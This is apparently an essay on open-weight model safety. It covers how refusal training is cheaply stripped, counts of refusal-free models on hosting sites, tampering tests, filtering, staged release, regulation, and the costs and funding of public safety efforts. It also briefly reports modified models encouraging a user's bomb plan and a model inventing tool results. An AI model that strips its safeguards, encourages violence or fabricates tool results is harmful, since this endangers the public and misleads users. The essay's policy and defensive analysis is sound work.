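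Their first premise is that safeguards don't survive modification. They cite researchers who removed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of computing. A safety test therefore covers only the model the developer published, and people may be using modified versions that would have failed it. Developers can partly address this by testing a version with its refusals removed, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did. But they can only test the modifications they think of, and someone may later combine the model with another or connect it to better tools.

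Gomes objects that retraining services expose closed models to the same attack. Toh and Jain reply that the company can detect the attack and cut off the customer.

The second premise is that publication can't be undone. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered it could produce child sexual abuse material. In December 2025, the model was no longer on its original page, but copies still circulated widely.

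Whether irreversibility justifies waiting depends on how likely the danger is and what a delay would teach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model brings benefits worth 5 units a year, and that with probability p it also causes harm worth 100 units. The developer considers two years:

- Publishing now is worth 10 − 100p on average.
- Waiting a year, learning whether the model is dangerous and publishing only if it isn't is worth 5(1 − p).

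Waiting a year is better than publishing immediately only if p is above about 5.3 per cent. Below that, the lost year of benefits outweighs the harm avoided, even though publishing is irreversible. But the calculation assumes that the developer finds out the truth during the year. If nobody studies the model in that time, waiting loses 5 units of benefit without producing any new information.

Waiting also gains little if a rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

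### Misuse that nobody can observe

The third premise of the case for control is that nobody can watch how people use a downloaded model. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an introduction for policymakers, gives the example of someone who uses one at home to plan a biological attack. There is typically no log of the conversation for anyone to notice.

Privacy is one reason honest people want open weights. Hugging Face had good reason to keep its credentials in-house, as does a clinic with patients' records. Monitoring also fails quite often. According to the NPR report, people have used popular hosted chatbots to plan mass violence and to make abuse images.

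The lack of monitoring makes the record of misuse hard to interpret. In December 2025, Transformer had seen few concrete cases of DeepSeek models causing serious harm, apart from some reported cyberattacks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. They are right that many failed or minor attempts would go unnoticed, but a catastrophe would be noticed, even if investigators never learned which model had helped. Years without one are therefore some evidence that the models of those years were safe, but much weaker evidence that more capable models will be.

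### Abilities that favour the attacker

Amodei's strongest argument is about biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. If attack is that much faster than defence, giving both sides the same model makes the world more dangerous, and the signatories' argument about equal tools fails for biology even if it holds for software.

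Amodei admits that this argument is conditional. He worries about the imbalance and wants tests to settle whether it exists. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, which suggests that such a danger from beginners was not yet near, but that result might not apply to a skilled person with a later model.

One technical reply is to filter the training data, which Thinking Machines suggests might keep much of the dangerous biology out of a model. Filtering looks far less promising for computer security, but defenders can repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population. Biology, where attackers may have the greatest advantage, is therefore also where developers have the best chance of removing dangerous abilities before release. If filtering worked on large models, it would answer much of Amodei's concern about biology without ending open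 releases. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules as another promising approach.

### How many modified models there are

Models without refusals are easy to find. The NPR report counted more than 6,000 on Hugging Face whose makers had removed refusals with one technique, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study from August 2025, had already found over 11,000 by tracing how models and datasets on such sites derive from one another. The counts of 11,000 and 6,000 don't show a trend, because the study covers models that lost their safeguards in several ways.

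*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without safeguards appeared within months of its release. OpenAI had delayed the release for extra safety tests.

The counts measure how available such models are, but not how many people use them or for what. NPR found only anecdotes about use. A person in a chat room sympathetic to Islamic State claimed to have asked one about explosives, members of a cybercrime forum discussed using one for scam calls, and people described making pornography with them. But the head of an AI security firm told NPR that such models are useful for catching criminals and for security research, and a counterterrorism researcher said that police might use them to simulate attacks.

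Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, was more disturbed by the tone of the answers than by the information in them. Some of the modified models cheerfully encourage a user who describes a plan for a bomb, which could push an isolated person further toward violence. GPT-4o had a similar problem with flattery, but here somebody has deliberately removed the training that might have prevented it.

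### What hosting sites forbid

Hugging Face's content policy bans illegal content and sexual material involving minors, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Before uploading, users must take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate harmful material. The company can remove content and suspend accounts. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to a clause quoted in another ConductAtlas record.

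Removing a model's refusals evidently isn't enough by itself to get it taken down, since thousands of these models remain on the site. Leaving them up is defensible if they have legitimate uses, but then the duty to reduce misuse has little effect on them.

Enforcement has also been slow in clearer cases. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. 404 Media reported that July that Civitai users had organised an archive and uploaded thousands of these models to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's report, and that at least one was explicitly for sexual images with a teenage-looking likeness.

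Civitai's ban made the models harder to find for anyone who relied on that site, but organised users moved them elsewhere within a few weeks. A common policy among the main hosts would close the easiest route to such models. It wouldn't remove copies on private computers, and the maker of one program for removing refusals told NPR that he is preparing to keep it available if the large platforms act.

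### Releasing a model in stages

Several proposals are meant to keep most of the benefits of openness while delaying or limiting the release of weights, which can't be undone. Under staged release, a developer widens access in steps and checks the evidence between them. Thinking Machines describes a sequence in which a few selected users can first send requests to a hosted model but can't change it. The general public then gets monitored access, and the developer may eventually publish the weights.

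Each step should produce information for the next. Defenders can look for flaws that the model makes easy to exploit, and public use shows, while the developer can still intervene, which kinds of misuse are common. The developer can also stop before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines says that the stages don't automatically end in open weights, and that a model held back today may become safe to publish once defences improve.

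The company admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should pause the process. Without such criteria, a developer under commercial pressure can call any delay a staged release. Staging also slows release, and an open model that arrives a year late may no longer interest anyone.

Hosted fine-tuning is a middle option between ordinary access and open weights. The customer supplies the training data and controls how the training works, but the weights stay on the provider's computers. A law firm could adapt a model to its own contracts this way, and the provider could still detect a customer who was training the model to help with weapons. Thinking Machines estimates that this preserves most of the benefits of openness, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells such a service, Tinker. Hosted fine-tuning also doesn't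 help anyone who can't send their data to an outside provider.

Developers can also give vetted people more access than the public gets. Security teams might get a model with fewer refusals, or permission to retrain it. The winners of a US government contest for automated cyber defence, for example, retrained a model to find and fix flaws. Safety researchers might get full access to the weights under supervision. But it is hard to decide whom to approve. A company can easily approve a large bank but will struggle to judge an independent researcher in a country where it has no staff, whereas public release would have served both.

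Toh and Jain propose that an independent body make these decisions instead of developers. It would place each model in one of three tiers based on its capability, its autonomy, its fields of use, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating on any of these would decide the tier, so an education model that could plan and carry out long tasks without supervision could not have open weights. Models in the top tier, including the most capable, would never have public weights.

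A Manhattan Institute paper proposes giving American laboratories the protection from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then rely on continued releases, which voluntary publication does not guarantee. The paper concedes, however, that only a narrow range of models would be both good enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

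All these arrangements depend on other developers doing something similar. Özcan and her co-authors point out that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. DeepSeek's documentation for a later model, V3.2, didn't mention pre-release safety testing, according to Transformer, though the company may have tested the model and kept the results private.

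### Tracing models after release

Tracing is the only one of these measures that could still work after the weights are public. One way to trace a text or image to its source is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's outputs. Gomes says a watermark can't prevent misuse but makes the user less anonymous, and that skilled attackers can often defeat it.

Tracing models works better, at least for public ones. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* started from a small set of labelled examples and used the links between models and datasets to identify thousands more. A hosting site could use similar links to find every public descendant of a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it would miss private copies, which a careful criminal would use.

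### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to open-weight developers, with some exemptions. As a guideline, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose AI if its training took more than about 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, such as evaluating and reducing that risk. The developer can contest the presumption.

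Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from documenting the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption requires a licence that lets people use, change and pass on the model, and it doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the first 70B Apertus model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. This puts Apertus, a public project, well above the first threshold and somewhat below the second. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, at about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, are below both.

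People who modify a model acquire a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes considers this a serious gap, because removing safeguards takes very little computing. Even the long attack in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training. Other laws can still apply. For example, under the EU's revised product liability rules, a company that deploys a modified model in a product may have to pay for the damage it causes.

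The Commission also has a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, that helps developers show compliance. As Özcan and colleagues describe, the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on explaining the risks to later users, because nobody can monitor the weights once they are released.

### The law in the United States and China

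American federal policy has mostly consisted of reporting rules, advice and voluntary commitments. A 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, examined open weights. According to Toh and Jain's summary of its report, the NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the models and act if they became more capable.

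That finding concerned the models of 2024, so neither side can rely on it for those of 2026. The recommendation that came with it remains more relevant, because a government must be able to evaluate models to tell when the finding stops being true.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal rules specifically on developing or releasing open-weight models. State legislatures have been more active. Gomes cites a count of 42 states that introduced AI bills in 2025, though fewer than a tenth of the bills became law. A year later, federal officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and Amodei wrote that the Trump administration had moved towards testing models before release. A ban on Chinese models would remove many of the base models a public project might want to improve, while a testing rule might not affect the project at all if it exempted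 less capable models, as some in the industry have proposed.

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues say they focus mostly on controlling content, protecting intellectual property and safeguarding users' rights, with less attention to dangerous abilities that emerge in advanced models. The measures are written for companies that offer a service to the public, so a Chinese company that runs a chatbot in China has to control what the chatbot tells people. Those controls don't carry over to model weights downloaded abroad.

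## What a public effort would build, what it would cost and who could pay

Laws and hosting rules still leave most decisions about an open model's safeguards to its developer. A public effort is easiest to justify where developers leave useful work undone, and their documentation gives some idea of where that is.

### What developers report

Casper and colleagues used Hugging Face download counts from October 2025 to find the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that had released a general-purpose model that year. They read the documentation for each organisation's most popular model family. The ten families include Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

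| Safeguard | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Methods for tracing copies | 0 of 10 |

The six mentions of training data are mostly brief. The documentation for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 covers it in one to three sentences, and only the documentation for IBM's Granite 3.3 gives it a separate section. Some of the longer accounts describe safety examples used after pretraining, not a filter on the pretraining corpus. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is the only case of tampering tests. The documentation for four families, including DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, mentions none of the five safeguards.

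The survey measures only what developers report, and they may do work they never write about. Casper and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gaps: developers don't use these methods, they use them without saying so, or good enough methods don't exist yet. If developers skip methods that work, a public effort would need to offer free tools or a reason to use them. If they use the methods without saying so, they need little more than a common reporting form. If good enough methods don't exist, more research is needed.

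The lack of good methods probably explains most of the silence about training against tampering, since the published defences did poorly when outsiders attacked them. It explains much less of the silence about tampering tests, because TamperBench is free and OpenAI has shown that a company can attack its own model before publishing it.

### Why developers have little reason to pay

Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, all included in the survey, give away safety filters, and they have a commercial reason to do so. A bank that builds a chatbot on IBM's Granite models doesn't want the chatbot to embarrass it, and IBM wants the bank to keep using Granite. Developers have less commercial reason to build a safeguard that survives deliberate retraining, because it mostly protects people who aren't their customers, such as the victim of someone who downloaded the model. The safeguard would also take money and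 time to build, and would often make the model less capable.

Casper and colleagues accept that private developers currently have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open models. They think researchers' incentives are also weak, because any defence can resist only some degree of attack, which makes the work risky and the reward small. François and colleagues describe reputation as a key motive where regulation is missing or unsettled. But reputation motivates developers most when people can trace a harm to a particular model, and they usually cannot when someone has downloaded the model and run it on a private computer.

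Competition makes the problem worse. If a safeguard makes a model worse at programming, programmers can switch to a rival that doesn't have it, and the developer that added it loses users without making them any safer.

How much this damages a public effort depends on whom the effort is trying to protect. If it is trying to protect ordinary users, its benefit depends on how many people use the improved models. Suppose a very careful public model prevents nine in ten harmful answers but accounts for only 1 per cent of all use. It prevents 0.9 per cent of harmful answers overall. A shared dataset that prevents one in five, in models that account for 30 per cent of use, prevents 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest improvement to popular models can do more good than an excellent model that few people use.

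Someone determined to do harm can choose the least protected of the capable models. Suppose five developers publish equally capable models and four of them filter out dangerous biology. A person who wants help with a pathogen will download the fifth. The filtering provides little protection against that person until the fifth developer adopts it too, unless the fifth model is clearly weaker than the others. A public effort can therefore help ordinary users a little more with each developer it persuades, but persuading most developers may do almost nothing to stop a skilled attacker.

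### A shared store of safety data and tests

The cheapest design would collect, check and maintain material that any developer could use. Much of this material already exists. Ai2 has published harmful requests alongside harmless ones that resemble them, MSafeTemp provides such requests in dozens of languages, and the code for the *Deep Ignorance* filter is public. The missing part is mostly maintenance. When the Apertus team found bad refusals and dangerous answers in NVIDIA's public safety data, it made its own corrected version. A maintained collection could have passed that correction on to everyone else using the original data.

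François and colleagues found a shortage of safety tests in languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound. A store could add the most needed tests first and set common formats so that different tools work together.

Only model developers would have to adopt the material, and they could do so without changing their product's name, licence or customers. Apertus and Olmo share safety prompts, so such reuse already happens. The main obstacle is timing, because a developer can add refusal examples late in training but has to apply a filter before pretraining starts, when an outside project has the least influence.

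The store could also fail by becoming outdated. Once a test is public, its questions end up in training data, and scores can rise without improvement in safety. The maintainers would have to keep some questions private and replace the others regularly.

Some of the most useful material can't be public. Xu and colleagues withhold the detailed criteria for their manual tests on weapons and child sexual abuse because the criteria would help people with bad intentions, though they share a report on request. A public store would need a restricted section and someone to decide who gets access, who would face the same vetting problems as developers.

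### A fully open model with safety built in

A project that trains its own model can apply every method from the start of training. Nguyen, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues proposed such a project in *SafeLMM*, written before the EU agreed on its AI Act. They asked for about 4.2 million chip-hours on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo and planned "safe by design" models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters that would handle images and 31 languages. LAION, the nonprofit behind OpenAssistant, was one of the partners.

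They mostly used "safe" to mean free of copyright problems, toxic language, bias and personal data. Rewriting text to remove these can easily go wrong. One of their examples began as an old text about Protestant institutions that kidnapped Catholic orphans, locked them up and changed their names so that relatives couldn't find them. Their software replaced the toxic words and changed the religion to suit readers in Japan. The result praises people who "rescue" poor Buddhist orphans and still change their names so that relatives can't find them. It presents abuse as charity, which would have taught a model something false and rather sinister. *Safety Pretraining* avoided this by keeping the wrongdoing in its rewritten texts and explaining why it was wrong.

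Apertus is the nearest existing project to this design. Its three lead institutions work with people from several other Swiss universities. One of the three, CSCS, grants Apertus time on its supercomputer, Alps, which the project has to share. For about two weeks during the training of version 1.5, another group needed the whole machine, so Xu and colleagues continued on nights and weekends. The project's image downloads also contacted so many blacklisted websites that internet providers blocked an address shared with other scientists on Alps. The engineers had to stop and build a better URL filter.

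The team's checks before release went further than those described in most of the documentation surveyed. The team made versions of each candidate model with the refusals removed, tested them by hand and gave them to outside evaluators. A single serious finding could have stopped the release. Fifteen organisations also tried the models a month before release to see whether they were ready for practical use. One organisation found that a faulty setting made the 70B model invent the results of tools it had called.

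The Apertus project has made less use of its control over pretraining. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe filters for toxic text, personal data and websites whose owners object to AI training, none of which would remove ordinary virology texts. On WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, the 70B version of Apertus 1.5 scores 56.7 per cent and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scores 57.1 per cent. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use of their models is the models' limited ability rather than safety training.

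A public model that stays weak will attract few users, so its good behavior will protect few people. But if it becomes as capable as its rivals, it will lose its main protection against misuse, which is its limited capability, and will need the filtering that Apertus has so far not reported.

Persuading companies and individual users to choose a public model over others would be harder than persuading developers to add a dataset. Public administrations are the most likely customers because many of them want to know what a model was trained on and to run it without a foreign supplier. A public model with few users can still be useful as a demonstration. For example, *Deep Ignorance* showed other developers that filtering can work, and nobody needed to use its small models as assistants for that.

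### A service that tests and repairs other people's models

The third design would be a service that works on models people already download. It would attack each popular new model, publish the results and, where it could, release a repaired version.

TamperBench supplies much of the testing software, but its comparison of 21 models was a one-time study. In 2026, an engineer with a full-time job elsewhere proposed something more permanent on Manifund, a website where people ask donors to fund projects. The engineer wants $13,400 to extend a public safety index called OSMSI from one model to more than twenty in three to four months. Each model would get a card with scores for resistance to jailbreaks, harmful ability and similar qualities. The index would also report the difference between a model's scores on public and private questions, a sensible way to detect models that were trained on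 the public questions. The engineer also plans to measure how much safety some of the models lose through retraining.

According to the request, hundreds or thousands of organisations repeat nearly the same safety tests on the same models. The request gives no count, but the claim is plausible because two companies that adapt the same Qwen model face many of the same questions.

A testing service needs less adoption than a new model does, because its results could influence a company choosing between two models even if neither developer cooperates. Repairs need much more adoption than a testing service, because someone has to choose the repaired copy over the original, which will usually have a more familiar name. Most people will probably never see the repaired copy unless the original developer adopts the repair or Hugging Face links to it on the original model's page.

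Repairs can also make a model worse at other tasks. The extra training with MSafeTemp made Apertus 8B refuse far fewer harmless requests but lowered its school mathematics score by nearly eight points. A user who noticed only the weaker mathematics would go back to the original model.

The number of models is another difficulty. Hugging Face hosted about 160,000 repositories of generative models in January 2023 and 1.57 million in November 2024, according to figures that François and colleagues cite. The service would have to concentrate on widely used models and leave obscure ones untested, including most models altered to remove their refusals.

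A public effort would also need permission to test models for safety. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers hinder good-faith safety testing with legal terms or technical obstacles, and don't consistently promise not to act against researchers who do it. A large public institution could negotiate that promise more easily than an engineer working in their spare time.

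### What it costs to train one model

Training computation is the largest item in the budget for a new model, and Apertus provides enough figures to estimate it. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Count the operations.** The simple rule of six operations per parameter per token gave 6.3 × 10^24 for the first 70B Apertus model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10^24, using a more detailed method.
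2. **Find the speed of a chip.** The main run took about 6 million chip-hours, or 2.16 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, a little under a third of its advertised maximum.
3. **Add the time lost to failures and restarts.** The figure of 6 million hours leaves these out. The team thinks that a well-prepared project could realistically train the model in 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is 90 × 24 × 4,096, or about 8.8 million chip-hours.
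4. **Multiply by a price.** At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the 8.8 million hours cost about $17.7 million.

Using the simple rule, assuming a speed of 4 × 10^14 and leaving out failures would give 4.4 million hours and $8.8 million, half the full estimate. The hourly price is the least certain number here, and each extra dollar per hour adds $8.8 million to the full estimate.

Electricity is a small part of this cost. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the chips used 5 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $500,000 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a project rents its chips, the rent already covers electricity.

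The sum also covers only the main run. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues report an allocation of 9 million chip-hours for the whole project, but the logged pretraining runs account for only about 2 million. Experiments, post-training, evaluation, unlogged runs and idle time took up the rest. If the same ratio applied to the 6 million hours of the first 70B run, the whole project would need 27 million hours and cost $54 million. That is probably too high, because the cost of experiments on small models doesn't have to triple when the cost of the final run does, but a project that budgeted only for its final run would still run out of money.

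### What a filter adds

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the study's 6.9-billion-parameter model. The computation a filter needs depends on how much text it reads, not on the size of the model trained on that text. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about ten times as much computation per token, so the same filter would take only about 0.08 per cent of the total. For the main Apertus run, which used 6 million chip-hours, that comes to roughly $10,000 at $2 an hour. Using 1 per cent, without adjusting for model size, would give $120,000, which is likely to be an overestimate.

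Checking whether the filter works costs more than running it, because a convincing test requires training two models that are identical except for the filter. Training a pair of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 41,000 chip-hours at the speed of the Apertus chips and cost around $82,000. Filtering in many languages would add to the cost, because experts would have to draw up and check a list of terms in each one.

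Computing costs therefore poorly explain why the most popular open models lack filtering. A company that spends millions of dollars on a training run can afford $10,000, or even $100,000, for filtering. More likely reasons are that filtering also removes harmless science, finding experts takes effort, and customers don't reward the work.

### A budget for the three designs

The table gives the rough cost of one year of each design, in millions of dollars. The estimates assume $2 per chip-hour and $150,000 a year for each full-time post, including overheads.

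| Item | Shared data and tests | Fully open 70B model | Testing and repair service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and annotation | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Filtering | 0.09 | 0.01 | – |
| Training or repair | – | 17.70 | 0.10 |
| Tampering tests | – | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Staff | 0.75 | 3.45 | 1.20 |
| Total | 1.22 | 21.78 | 1.99 |

**Data and annotation.** The table includes $200,000 for one new set of expert questions, based on the cost of WMDP. The first two designs also include $180,000 for 1,000 human judgements in each of 60 languages, at an assumed $3 each. OpenAssistant collected far more judgements from volunteers, but volunteers can't write reliable questions about pathogens.

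**Filtering.** The store's filtering cost covers running a filter over 15 trillion tokens and training the pair of small models used to test it. The large model reuses that filter, so its filtering cost covers only running it.

**Training or repair.** Safety training is evidently very cheap once somebody has a model and good data. At the assumed price, the two-hour charter stage for the smaller Apertus model would cost $512. The testing service is assumed to repair 20 models of about that size, needing ten attempts for each.

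**Tampering tests.** Running the 17-hour, two-chip attack from *Deep Ignorance* would cost $68. Matching TamperBench's nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings each, would take 360 such runs and cost about $24,500 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The table allows for 20 such models in the service and for one model ten times as large in the second column. OSMSI's request includes $8,000 for chips, or at most $400 per model, which would pay for about six of these attacks. With that money, OSMSI could rank models on ordinary questions but couldn't search for the worst case.

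**Staff.** Xu and colleagues list 23 people in the core team for Apertus 1.5 and about 90 other contributors. The table counts the 23 as full-time posts for one year and leaves out the other contributors. Many of these people may work on the project only part-time, so the estimate could be too high or too low. The five posts for the store and the eight for the service are guesses. Salaries are easy to overlook in this field, and OSMSI requests no money for them.

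None of the totals includes outside testing by people. Apertus and Thinking Machines both had help from outside organisations before their releases, and a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices would be a large project in itself.

**Upkeep.** Most of the cost of the store and the service would recur every year, because staff account for more than half of each. A model, by contrast, has to be replaced. At the assumed price, the 9 million chip-hours allocated to Apertus 1.5 would have cost $18 million, about the same as the estimate for training the first 70B model from scratch. Upkeep was part of the reason OpenAssistant ended, even though its data had cost nothing.

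The totals are good enough to compare the designs but not to apply for a grant. If chips cost $4 an hour instead of $2, the cost of the model would rise to almost $40 million. The store would cost about $90,000 more, and the service about $590,000 more. Under any reasonable assumptions, the store and the service, which work with other people's models, would cost a small fraction of what a new large model would.

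### Money for safety research in general

Several large programmes fund AI safety research without singling out open models. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from the major American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed 21 areas for funding in 2025. The area closest to open weights is robust unlearning, meaning unlearning that is hard to reverse. Open Philanthropy did not mark it as a favourite, and the call gives a single sum for all 21 areas.

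The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund with public, philanthropic and industry backers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces the company's contribution to the fund, which covers a wide range of subjects, including game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. The foundation Schmidt Sciences invited proposals in 2026 on understanding and controlling the risks of frontier AI, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Both programmes could support work that helps open models, but neither description makes them a priority.

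Two smaller funds are more restrictive. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a fund backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists for research on deployed versions of the most advanced models. The fund is better suited to testing an existing product than to experimenting with pretraining data. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme that considers only researchers nominated by experts. One of its listed grants, to Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland, covers attacks by retraining.

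| Programme | Sum and date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call | about $40 million planned over five months in 2025 | AI safety research |
| Alignment Project | over £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI | alignment research |
| Schmidt Sciences | up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and more, per project; deadline May 2026 | research on frontier AI risks |
| FAR.AI's grants | $12 million from Open Philanthropy | AI safety research |
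| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million | research on deployed frontier models |
| Thinking Machines' grants | up to $50,000 in credits per grant, 2026 | safety of open-weight models |
| CSCS grant for Apertus 1.5 | 9 million chip-hours | a fully open model |

The sums in the column can't be meaningfully added up because the FAR.AI money came from Open Philanthropy, some of the sums are only planned, and the programmes cover different periods.

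### Money for open models and for their safety

The largest contribution to an open model in the table is computing time. CSCS already had the supercomputer, so it could support Apertus without finding $18 million to rent chips. Other countries with research supercomputers could do the same, and SafeLMM took this approach when it requested time on Leonardo. But the public still gives something up, because other scientists could have used the time.

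A full count of money for open models and shared tools would also include organisations that build or fund them directly. Ai2 develops Olmo and its safety datasets, ROOST is a nonprofit that makes open-source safety tools, and Current AI is a partnership that supports AI in the public interest. Their budgets suit a shared store better than research grants do, because maintaining tools that others use is already part of their work. Only some of that money would count as spending on open-weight safety, since a grant that makes an open model better at science may not make it any more resistant to tampering.

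Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* describes the only programme in the table that is specifically for the safety of open-weight models. The company suggests work on three of the survey's five safeguards: better classifiers for dangerous training data, safety training that survives retraining, and tests of what a determined attacker could achieve with the weights. It doesn't suggest work on staged release or methods for tracing copies, though researchers may propose other subjects. It also asks whether training can improve a model's defensive computer skills more than its offensive ones.

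At $2 per chip-hour, $50,000 would rent 25,000 chip-hours, enough for hundreds of long attacks on a small model. The grants come as credits for Tinker, the company's service for retraining models, so a researcher can't spend them on salaries, expert annotators or a pretraining run elsewhere. They suit a doctoral student who already has a salary and wants to test a defence, but they would not keep a shared store running.

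The two cheaper designs are well within the range of ordinary grants. Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of between $50,000 and $5 million, including some for new organisations, and a year of either design would have cost less than the upper limit. The large model would have taken more than half of the $40 million total. The cheaper designs would be harder to fund for longer, because Open Philanthropy expected single projects to last six months to two years, and Schmidt Sciences' grants run for one to three. A store of tests would still need new questions in its fourth year, or it would lose much of its value.

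Model developers are the other obvious source of steady money, since shared tests would save them work. They already contribute to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. OpenAI says its grant has no influence on how the Alignment Project selects research, and an independent institute runs the AI Safety Fund. A service that publishes unfavourable results about its donors' models would need at least that much independence from them. It would also need several donors, so that no single company could end the tests by withdrawing its money.
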